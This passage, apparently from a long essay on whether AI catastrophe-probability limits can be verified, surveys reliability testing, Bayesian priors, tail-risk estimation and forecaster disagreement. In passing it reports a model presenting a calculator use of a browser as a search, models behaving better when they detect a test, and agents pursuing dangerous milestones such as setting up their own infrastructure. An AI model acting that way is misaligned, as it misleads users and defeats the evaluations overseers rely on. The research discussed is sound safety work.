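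One source of evidence is debugging. Programmers run the software until it fails, fix the fault and run it again, and a statistical model estimates how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini did this with failure data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22.1 |
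| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. This happened because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

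Next they considered a program that runs for t₀ hours without failing at all. For an observer who starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, they derived the probability of surviving a further t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion more hours require a billion failure-free hours first. An observer can do better only by starting with a strong prior. In one of their examples, someone sees 1,000 failure-free hours and ends up with even odds that the program will survive a million. That person must have put the probability at 46 percent before the test, so the test raised it by only 4 percentage points.

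A good track record isn't enough to show that the limit is met either. If all n systems a company has produced with its methods were acceptable, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one is acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a chance of about 8 percent that the next system falls short. Combining the track record with a failure-free test helps, but the evidence is still far too weak. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme requirements for systems that rely on complex software. They attributed this to a shortage of evidence, which better statistics cannot fix. Even engineers who had met the requirement would not know it until the product had been used a very great deal.

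They thought the requirements were still meaningful. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about nine hours a day, has about one chance in ten of a single such failure in 30 years. That seems a reasonable requirement for one critical system, since an aircraft has many. So a requirement can have a clear meaning for passengers, and can guide designers, even if no test could confirm it. The argument applies only partly to AI, because a fleet of similar aircraft provides a long run of cases and a single AI release does not.

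In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. They also examined six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue perfectly. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Having several separately written programs vote would not solve the problem, because the programs may fail together, and ruling that out would take just as much testing. Butler and Finelli called this "a terrible bind" for engineers, who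 could either relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or stop expecting experiments to confirm the number.

### A claim and the confidence in it

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explained that their 1993 work had shown how much failure-free operation a particular claim needs at a particular level of confidence, and had left readers to judge whether that much was practical. They said they had set no ceiling, although many later authors cited the work as proof that software can never support a claim better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. A developer can therefore support a claim only at a particular level of confidence.

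The pairing shows up in the formula for a clean record. After n clean trials, the classical confidence that p is below x is about 1 − e^(−nx). For a record of 100,000 clean trials,

- x = 3 × 10⁻⁵ has a confidence of 95 percent,
- x = 10⁻⁵ has a confidence of 63 percent,
- x = 10⁻⁶ has a confidence of about 10 percent.

The same record supports all three claims. If a statute requires a probability "below one in a million" but sets no confidence level, an inspector can't tell whether this developer has passed. Littlewood and Strigini hold that the confidence must also cover doubts about the assumptions and the quality of the evidence, which this formula leaves out, and they would express this overall confidence as a probability. That probability is a degree of belief, which raises the question of whose belief it should be.

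Computers had also become much faster by 2011, so engineers could simulate far more operation than before. Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this but noted that engineers then have to trust the simulator and the *oracle*, the part of the test that decides whether each output was correct. A billion clean runs prove little if the oracle misses the kind of failure that matters. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, lists three conditions for relying on records from real use: the software must stay exactly the same throughout, future users must supply the same mix of inputs, and someone must have noticed every failure. It adds that engineers can't relax these conditions slightly and accept slightly less confidence, because a small change in how people use software can produce a large change in what it does.

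OpenAI has measured how well a simulation of chatbot use predicts misbehaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, deleted its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They then compared how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the simulation and after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned its use of a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated environment differed from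 the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost 100 percent of the time, but only 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones. However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It also replays what past users wrote, so it may miss new things an attacker would do with a more capable model.

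### A certificate with a pass mark

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, would build statistical testing into the law. A regulator first fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain, ε, of input variations that the system must handle. A statistical tool then computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate within that domain, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The regulator makes the value judgment in public, leaving the tester only to measure. Because the tool needs no access to the system's internals, a second tester could repeat the measurement with the same δ and ε, which brings the scheme close to what a checkable limit requires.

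The first part of the tool, RoMA, takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in its leading wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell-shaped normal curve, perhaps after rescaling, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would give a wrong answer on such copies. The second part, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

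In the validation work that Levy and Perl report, RoMA came within 1 percent of the exact answer on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. It took under 16 minutes, while exact calculation took hours. In a test with random typing errors in text, it estimated that the answer stayed correct 94.44 percent of the time, and the true figure was 94.61 percent. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is very small for most purposes, but it is 1,700 times as large as a limit of 10⁻⁶, so these results are little evidence of accuracy at the level a catastrophe limit would need. The scores from language models also often fail the test for a normal curve, and the formal guarantee then doesn't apply, even if the estimate is accurate.

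The margin of error is another obstacle. gRoMA takes it from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from the true mean. For a margin t and an error probability α, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2t²).

If the limit is 10⁻⁶, the margin must be no larger than that, since even an estimate of zero fails once the tester adds a bigger one. At 95 percent confidence,

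n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹².

A tester who processed 1,000 inputs a second would need about 58 years, and RoMA has to make many altered copies of each input. Counting failures directly would take far less testing, since 3 million trials without a failure would support the same limit. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it has to hold for every possible failure rate, including rates near one half, where chance variation is greatest. The number of trials it requires doesn't fall when failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is notoriously conservative. Their case study, an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, is a proof of concept and reports no measured rate.

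A better inequality would not widen what the certificate covers. RoMA treats failures as random accidents, as aviation engineers do. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, inputs outside the chosen domain, and events unlike any the system has met. The tool counts only wrong outputs, whereas a limit on catastrophe concerns what people do with the outputs and how many people die. For a braking system, counting wrong outputs comes fairly close to measuring that harm, but for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a weapon, the certificate leaves out most of what the limit is meant to cover.

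### Reading the tail

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) proposes a method for predicting failures too rare to appear in a test. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it refuses once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*, and can measure it even when every answer in the test was harmless. After a logarithmic transformation, the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

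In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings for this task, it was that close 72 percent of the time, and it was too low in 34 percent of cases. Such forecasts are useful for finding problems before release, but a regulator applying a limit of 10⁻⁶ often could not tell 3 × 10⁻⁷ from 3 × 10⁻⁶. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. They expect the trend to continue, but nobody has checked it that far out. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, and did not study attackers who adapt.

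Later work measures small probabilities more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects the count for how much likelier each answer became. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. But an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on the questions a model is likely to get wrong. It estimates error rates between 0.01 and 0.1 percent with a relative standard error of about 1 percent, but those rates are still at least 100 times higher than 10⁻⁶.

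*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4, produce extremely long or repetitive answers. It uses artificial prompts drawn from a distribution that could be specified exactly, and warns against treating the results as rates in real use. The estimates varied greatly with the choice of distribution. A law could prescribe a distribution, just as it could name a reference class, but the resulting probability would apply only to prompts drawn from that distribution.

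### Counting the steps before a catastrophe

If a catastrophe requires several steps, a developer could measure how often each step occurs instead of waiting for the catastrophe. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study an AI agent that must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers start the agent at each milestone and record whether it gets past. For a single uninterrupted run through four milestones, the probability of success is at most the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, which is small even when each factor is fairly large. By their formula, if the agent fails all 24 tests at each milestone (96 in all), testers can be 95 percent confident that the product is below 10⁻⁶. Testing the whole task directly would take 3 million trials, all of which the agent would have to fail.

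Most of that saving comes from assumptions. An agent in the world can try many times, so the risk depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose the target is at most a 1 percent chance that the agent completes the task, and there are ten clean tests at each of the four milestones. At 97.5 percent confidence, these tests show that the target is met for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The agent must also be unable to skip a milestone. And at every point in the real campaign, whatever has happened before, its chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that the tests do not check it. It would be false if a hidden cause affected several milestones at once. For example,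 if one campaign in a thousand has some feature that makes every attempt succeed, a two-milestone task succeeds once in a thousand campaigns, although multiplying the separate rates gives one in a million.

This gives the regulator a better reason than the count alone to care about low filter-failure rates, because it shows what would have to be true for low rates to make a catastrophe unlikely. But the milestones cover only what the agent does. If a person uses the model's advice in a laboratory, the later steps happen outside the test, and somebody has to estimate them another way.

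### Proving that a fault is absent

A proof can replace a great deal of testing if it covers the faults that could cause the failure in question. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice and formal proof, which aim to remove faults altogether, are evidence for a *probability of perfection*, the probability that a system has no such fault, rather than direct evidence that an imperfect system fails less than once in a billion hours. A probability of perfection is useful because a system with no such fault stays safe however long it runs.

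*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how to use such a probability. A complex channel does the normal work, and beside it sits a channel simple enough that it may be perfect, whose job is to bring the system to a safe state if the first one fails dangerously. Let P_A be the probability that the complex channel fails when called on, P_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, and C the probability that a common cause defeats both. The probability of a dangerous failure is then at most about

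C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

If P_A and P_B are both 10⁻³ and C is 10⁻⁵, the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor might plausibly support each claim of one in a thousand, and the two combine into a much stronger claim. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from C, and British nuclear practice does not allow a claim below 10⁻⁵ for C.

Proof can also reduce the amount of testing a program needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) proves that a program is correct on most inputs and samples only the rest. If the unproved inputs make up a fraction w of use and fail at a rate p_R, the overall failure rate is w × p_R. If the target is 10⁻⁹ and all but one in a million inputs are proved correct, testing only has to show that p_R is at most 10⁻³, which takes about 3,000 failure-free runs instead of 3 billion.

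All of this requires a precise definition of the fault. A developer might prove that a small program never lets an AI agent connect to a computer outside an approved list, but nobody has a comparable definition of helping someone build a weapon. Levy and Perl also note that exact verification becomes impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. And as Littlewood and Strigini stressed, a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. So the best candidates for perfection are simple devices around a model, such as a switch that cuts off its network access. Even a perfect switch protects only against dangers that cutting off access would stop, and it does nothing once someone has downloaded the model's weights.

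## Whose degree of belief would count under a Bayesian reading?

When tests and proofs can't show that the probability of catastrophe is as low as one in a million, somebody has to judge it. On the Bayesian reading, that person's degree of belief is the probability, so different people will have different probabilities for the same release. A law that used "probability" in this sense would have to specify whose degree of belief counts, or how to arrive at a probability.

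### From a bet to a probability

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability as a price. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain release causes a catastrophe within a year, and an assessor would buy or sell it for 3 cents. The assessor's probability of catastrophe is then 3 percent. This definition does not require anyone to imagine repeating the release.

The assessor's prices must also be consistent with each other. Suppose the assessor values a ticket on catastrophe through misuse at 2 cents, and a ticket on catastrophe through any other cause at 2 cents. A bettor could sell the assessor those two tickets for 4 cents and buy the general ticket for 3. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bettor keeps a cent. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the theorems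 that make this an argument for following the rules of probability. They show that people are open to a Dutch book if and only if their prices break those rules.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who had developed a similar theory in 1926, saw that real bets measure degrees of belief poorly, because people don't bother about trifling sums and the value of large sums is not proportional to the amount. Both problems are severe for a catastrophe limit. At a probability of one in a million, a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent, and a ticket worth $1 has to pay $1 million. The catastrophe might also leave the winner with no use for the money.

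Ramsey therefore worked from preferences. He began with something a person doesn't care about, such as the result of a coin toss. If the person is indifferent between "the better prize on heads, the worse on tails" and the reverse, that person gives heads a probability of one half. Ramsey used such gambles to build a scale, u, of how much the person values different outcomes. To find the person's probability for an event X, he looked for an outcome A that the person values exactly as much as a gamble that yields B if X happens and C if it doesn't. Then

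P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

If C is worth 0 on the scale, B is worth 100 and A is worth 3, the person's probability for X is 3 percent. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that someone's preferences determine a unique set of probabilities if they satisfy certain consistency axioms.

Under a Bayesian reading, the probability of an event is unique only for a given person. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that people bet on specific events, so they must have probabilities that aren't long-run frequencies. It adds that people with different beliefs and temperaments may have different probabilities for the same event.

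### What coherence leaves open

Followers of de Finetti require only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent and that the person revise them by Bayes' rule. These rules constrain how one person's degrees of belief relate to each other, but the person can start with any coherent set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that someone could satisfy both rules while being certain that "this sentence" rules the universe.

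Objective Bayesians want evidence to settle more of what a person should believe. Jon Williamson says people should match their degrees of belief to the evidence and otherwise spread them evenly over the basic outcomes. But somebody has to list those outcomes, and the probabilities depend on the list. With no evidence, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would get one half each. If the list were "catastrophe through misuse", "catastrophe through loss of control" and "no catastrophe", the probability of catastrophe would be two thirds. The philosopher Timothy Williamson goes further and holds that evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree, whatever anyone believes, much as the evidence in a criminal case may strongly support one suspect's guilt. He also says we should resist demands for an operational definition of that degree. If he is right, a probability limit could be well defined,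 but an inspector would still need some way to find the number.

A lawmaker could name the assessor, for instance the regulator's chief scientist. The limit would then be well defined, since that person's stated belief is a fact, but another competent scientist might reach the opposite verdict. A lawmaker could instead write a prior into the statute. Two assessors who used that prior, and agreed on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, would have to reach the same answer. Or the statute could prescribe a procedure, such as taking the median of a panel's estimates. Fixing the prior does the most to make the limit checkable, but it also lets the statute's drafter decide many cases in advance, as a small calculation shows.

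### One record, two failures and a pass

Suppose a system has completed 1,000 independent trials without failing, and the law requires the probability of failure in the next trial to be below 10⁻⁶. Three assessors agree on the record and differ only in their priors.

One uses a *uniform prior*, which treats every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial fails. Another uses the *Jeffreys prior*, named after the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. Statisticians like it because it gives consistent answers whether they work with the rate itself or with, say, its logarithm. It gives 0.5/(n + 1). The third assessor has looked at how the system works and is 90 percent sure that it can't fail at all, with the other 10 percent of belief spread uniformly.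 For this assessor, the probability is

[0.1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [0.9 + 0.1 / (n + 1)].

| Prior | Probability of failure before any trial | After 1,000 clean trials | Verdict at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | fail |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | fail |
| 90 percent on a zero rate, the rest uniform | 0.05 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | pass |

The assessors' answers differ by a factor of about 9,000, though none of them has made a mistake. An assessor who starts with a 50 percent belief that the rate is zero, rather than 90 percent, would still just pass, but one who starts with 49 percent would just fail. With more testing, the other assessors would eventually pass too, but the one with the uniform prior would need about a million clean trials and the one with the Jeffreys prior about half a million.

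Someone who holds a uniform prior on the failure rate is almost certain, before any testing, that the system breaks the law, so the prior is not neutral. They believe there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below the legal limit of 10⁻⁶.

The assessors nearly agree once a failure occurs. With one failure in 1,000 trials, the uniform prior gives about 0.002, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.0015, and the third assessor, who now has to abandon the zero rate, also gives 0.002. Statisticians often choose priors for mathematical convenience because they expect to have enough data that the choice will hardly matter. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, observe that safety engineers rarely have that much data. If a robot fails catastrophically, its makers usually redesign it, and the failure data then describe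 only the old design. Zhao and colleagues consider any standard family of priors questionable in such cases.

### Taking the worst prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires an assessor to state and defend only a few beliefs, such as "I am 75 percent sure that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁵". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

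Let θ be the assessor's belief that the failure rate is at most ε, an engineering goal, and let b be the higher rate that the regulator will tolerate. After n clean trials, the least favourable prior puts all of θ at ε, the worst rate that the stated belief allows. It puts the rest just above b, where the system breaks the limit but is as likely as possible to have produced a clean record. The assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is then

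θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This is a degree of belief about the system, unlike a classical confidence level. With θ = 0.75, ε = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴, it rises from 75 percent before testing to 88 percent after 10,000 failure-free trials and to more than 99 percent after 50,000.

A limit of 10⁻⁶ is harder to verify. Suppose the law demanded 95 percent confidence that the limit was met. An assessor who started out 75 percent confident that the rate was below 10⁻⁷ would need about 2 million clean trials. One who started at 90 percent would need about 830,000, and one who started at 95 percent would need none. The method removes arguments about the exact shape of the prior, but a developer could still avoid about a million trials by finding an assessor who was somewhat more confident to begin with.

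Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much more evidence this caution requires. Their example is software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's protection system. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior must see it handle 4,602 demands without failure to be about 99 percent sure that it will handle the next 46. Salako and Muhammad then keep only three facts about that prior: how much belief it puts on a failure probability per demand below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. With the worst prior that fits those facts, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands, roughly ten times as many.

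Moving the upper boundary from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowers the requirement to about 39,000, although the new boundary fits the uniform prior equally well. The worst prior also changes with the claim. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the method's conservatism as relative, not absolute, and a statute that required "the most conservative prior" would have to specify the claim for which the prior must be conservative. They add that for very high reliability, the few stated beliefs must still strongly influence the result.

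### When a clean record lowers confidence

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this assumption. Their model has a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals the ordinary failure rate, the trials are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. If λ = 1, the system repeats its first result for ever, so a system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would have a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, however many tests were run.

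Take the assessor with 75 percent belief in a rate of at most 10⁻⁵ and a limit of 10⁻⁴, and add a 5 percent belief that results cluster in this way. In the least favourable case, confidence that the system meets the limit develops roughly as follows:

| Clean trials | Trials certainly independent | 5 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
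| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

After about 36,000 trials, every further success makes the assessor with doubts *less* confident. A system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ should fail about ten times in a million trials, so if it has never failed, the assessor begins to suspect that the tests can't reveal failures. The tests may be too easy, or the tester may not recognise a failure when it happens. An AI model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would produce the same record.

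The result is a worst case. The assessor has put no belief on rates far below 10⁻⁵ that the method is obliged to respect, so the method ignores them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show what happens when the assessor has some belief that the software contains no faults at all. Confidence then no longer collapses, but it levels off at

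θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ],

where θ is now the belief in perfection and φ is the belief that successes cluster. With θ at 70 percent and φ at 5 percent, the ceiling is about 93 percent. If the law demanded 95 percent, this assessor could never certify the system by running more tests of the same kind. The assessor would need evidence of another kind, for example that the tests catch faults that someone has planted on purpose.

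Salako and Zhao also apply the method to self-driving cars, with a limit of one fatal event per hundred million miles. In some of their scenarios, a record with a few failures eventually supports more confidence than a record with none, because the failures help to rule out the suspicion that the record is good for some reason other than the cars' safety.

### Can anyone audit a belief?

Even a law that fixed a method would depend on the beliefs assessors put into it, so a regulator would want to know whether those beliefs deserve trust. One test already used for forecasters is whether they are *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10 percent of the days given a 10 percent chance of rain, on about 20 percent of the days given a 20 percent chance, and so on. Ramsey similarly thought that if a person infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow,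 the best degree of belief for that person is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

Nobody can run this test for probabilities near 10⁻⁶. Suppose an assessor gives 1,000 different events a probability of one in a million each, and their real frequency is one in ten thousand. The estimates are too low by a factor of 100, yet there is a 90 percent chance that none of the events happens and the record looks perfect. As with failure-free trials, it would take about 3 million such forecasts without an event to show that the real frequency is below 10⁻⁶. Good calibration on questions about elections or software releases, where the probabilities lie between 1 and 99 percent, is evidence of good judgment, but it doesn't show that the assessor can distinguish 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁴.

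A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for grading forecasts under which people expect their best score when they state what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. If q is the stated probability, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. For someone whose real belief is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q = p. A person who believes 30 percent but states 10 percent expects to lose an extra 0.04. A person who believes 10⁻⁴ but states 10⁻⁶ expects to lose an extra 0.00000001. The rule does reward honesty at this level, but by an amount too small to influence anyone.

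A logarithmic rule, under which the penalty is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, gives a larger penalty for the understatement. But that penalty applies only if the catastrophe happens, and the forecaster believes the chance of that is 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, someone who understated the risk scores slightly better than an honest colleague.

When forecasts can't be scored by waiting for the outcome, researchers have tried *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. This gives forecasters a reason to think carefully. It can also show whether two panels tend to agree, but not whether both are wrong in the same direction.

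### How far forecasters disagree

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on particular risks how likely they thought such events were. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated in teams over several months, but this did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. The median superforecaster's final probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert's was 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2 percent and 12 percent.

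The institute then had 11 sceptics of extinction risk from AI and 11 people worried about it discuss the subject for eight weeks in 2023. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, which narrowed the gap from a factor of 250 to a factor of about 170. The participants had read each other's arguments at length, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain much of the difference. They seem to have come to the evidence with different priors.

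By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-range questions had been resolved for the institute to check the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The institute did not find that people with better short-range records agreed about the long-range risk, so a regulator cannot use those records to choose between the low and high estimates.

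A panel's answer can also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk from AI was many thousands of times lower when the question asked for odds and listed other unlikely events for comparison than when it asked for a percentage. A statute that prescribed a panel would therefore also have to specify the questionnaire.

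### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on such figures. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can point to past cases, but extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a physical theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves subjective judgment, which they regard as a guess with a number attached. They note that in the 2022 tournament, the 75th percentile forecast among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile forecast among superforecasters. Nobody can measure skill at forecasting unique or extremely rare events, so there is no way to tell which forecaster to believe.

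They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that "experts feel that the risk is 3 percent" isn't such a reason. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

One reply is that a regulator that allows a release has already judged the risk small enough, and a stated number at least lets others challenge that judgment. This is a good argument for asking assessors for numbers, but a weaker one for a binding limit. A regulator can use rough numbers to compare two safeguards even if it can't tell 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁴, but it may need to make that distinction to enforce a limit.

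Others point to the record of people who forecast one-off events. The blogger Scott Alexander argued earlier in 2024, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, that probabilities for such events carry information even when there is no obvious series of similar cases to base them on. Good forecasters do show this on questions about wars and elections, so Narayanan and Kapoor's word "guess" understates what skilled judgment can do. But the evidence comes from moderate probabilities that people could check against outcomes within a few years, and a limit of one in a million is far outside that range.

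Although these forecasters disagree, the superforecasters and the experts would both judge that AI as a whole exceeds Stuart Russell's proposed limit, and this is the strongest reply in favour of a probability limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, roughly 5,000 times Russell's limit, and the experts' median is higher still. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that both medians could be far too high, since scoring hardly penalizes people who overstate tiny risks, and the survey with the two question forms suggests that this worry is realistic. The forecasts also cover all of AI over most of a century, while a regulator has to decide about one model. That model's share of the risk might be a tenth or a billionth of the total, and the tournament didn't ask about that.

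### What an honest number would cost

The assessors discussed so far have tried to state what they believe, but a developer has a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this problem among the weaknesses of defining degrees of belief by betting, since people may have a motive to misrepresent their opinions, and their bets then reflect that motive as well as their beliefs.

A regulator could try to deter developers from understating risk by using de Finetti's definition of probability as a betting price. A developer that claims a risk of 10⁻⁶ would have to sell catastrophe cover at that price, which is $1,000 for every $1 billion of cover. If the developer really believes the risk is 10⁻⁴, it values that cover at $100,000 and expects to lose $99,000 on the sale. That loss is trivial if the release is worth $1 billion in profit. The expected loss would outweigh the profit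 only if the developer had to sell more than about $10 trillion of cover. A fine imposed after a catastrophe would have to be about as large to have the same effect, and no company could pay it.

A developer can get a low estimate without anyone lying, by consulting assessors until one gives a figure below the limit. If each independent assessor has a 10 percent chance of giving such a figure, a developer that consults ten has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one. Requiring the regulator to choose the assessors, or the developer to disclose every estimate it has commissioned, would prevent this. But a regulator may choose cautious assessors, because the public is more likely to blame it for a disaster it allowed than for a useful product it delayed.

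The statute could go further and prescribe how to choose the panel, what to ask it and how to combine the answers. The limit would then be well defined, because the procedure yields one number, and a developer would have little room to influence the result. To test whether compliance can also be checked, a regulator could give each file to two panels that don't communicate and see how often they agree on whether the limit is met.

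## What difference does it make whether the uncertainty is chance or ignorance?

Two panels could agree that each deployment has a one-in-a-thousand probability of causing a catastrophe and still expect very different futures. Suppose there are 1,000 deployments. One panel thinks that each of them runs its own risk, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − (1 − 10⁻³)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

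or 63 percent. The other panel thinks the deployments are almost certainly harmless, but it puts a probability of one in a thousand on a shared defect that would make all of them fail. On that view the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 0.1 percent, but if there is one, there will be a thousand.

The expected number of catastrophes is exactly one whether the uncertainty is chance or ignorance, so neither a limit per deployment nor a cap on expected loss distinguishes the two. Under a limit on the chance of any catastrophe across the industry, independent risks would count as about 630 times worse. Someone who worried mainly about whether society could recover might still prefer independent risks, since they would produce four or more catastrophes only about 2 percent of the time.

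The right response to a failure also differs. If a shared defect causes failures at different times, the first one shows that every other deployment is in danger, and a regulator who can shut them down quickly would prevent most of the harm. If the risks are independent and their size is known, one catastrophe is no reason to think the other 999 deployments are more dangerous than before.

### Copies of a model share its defects

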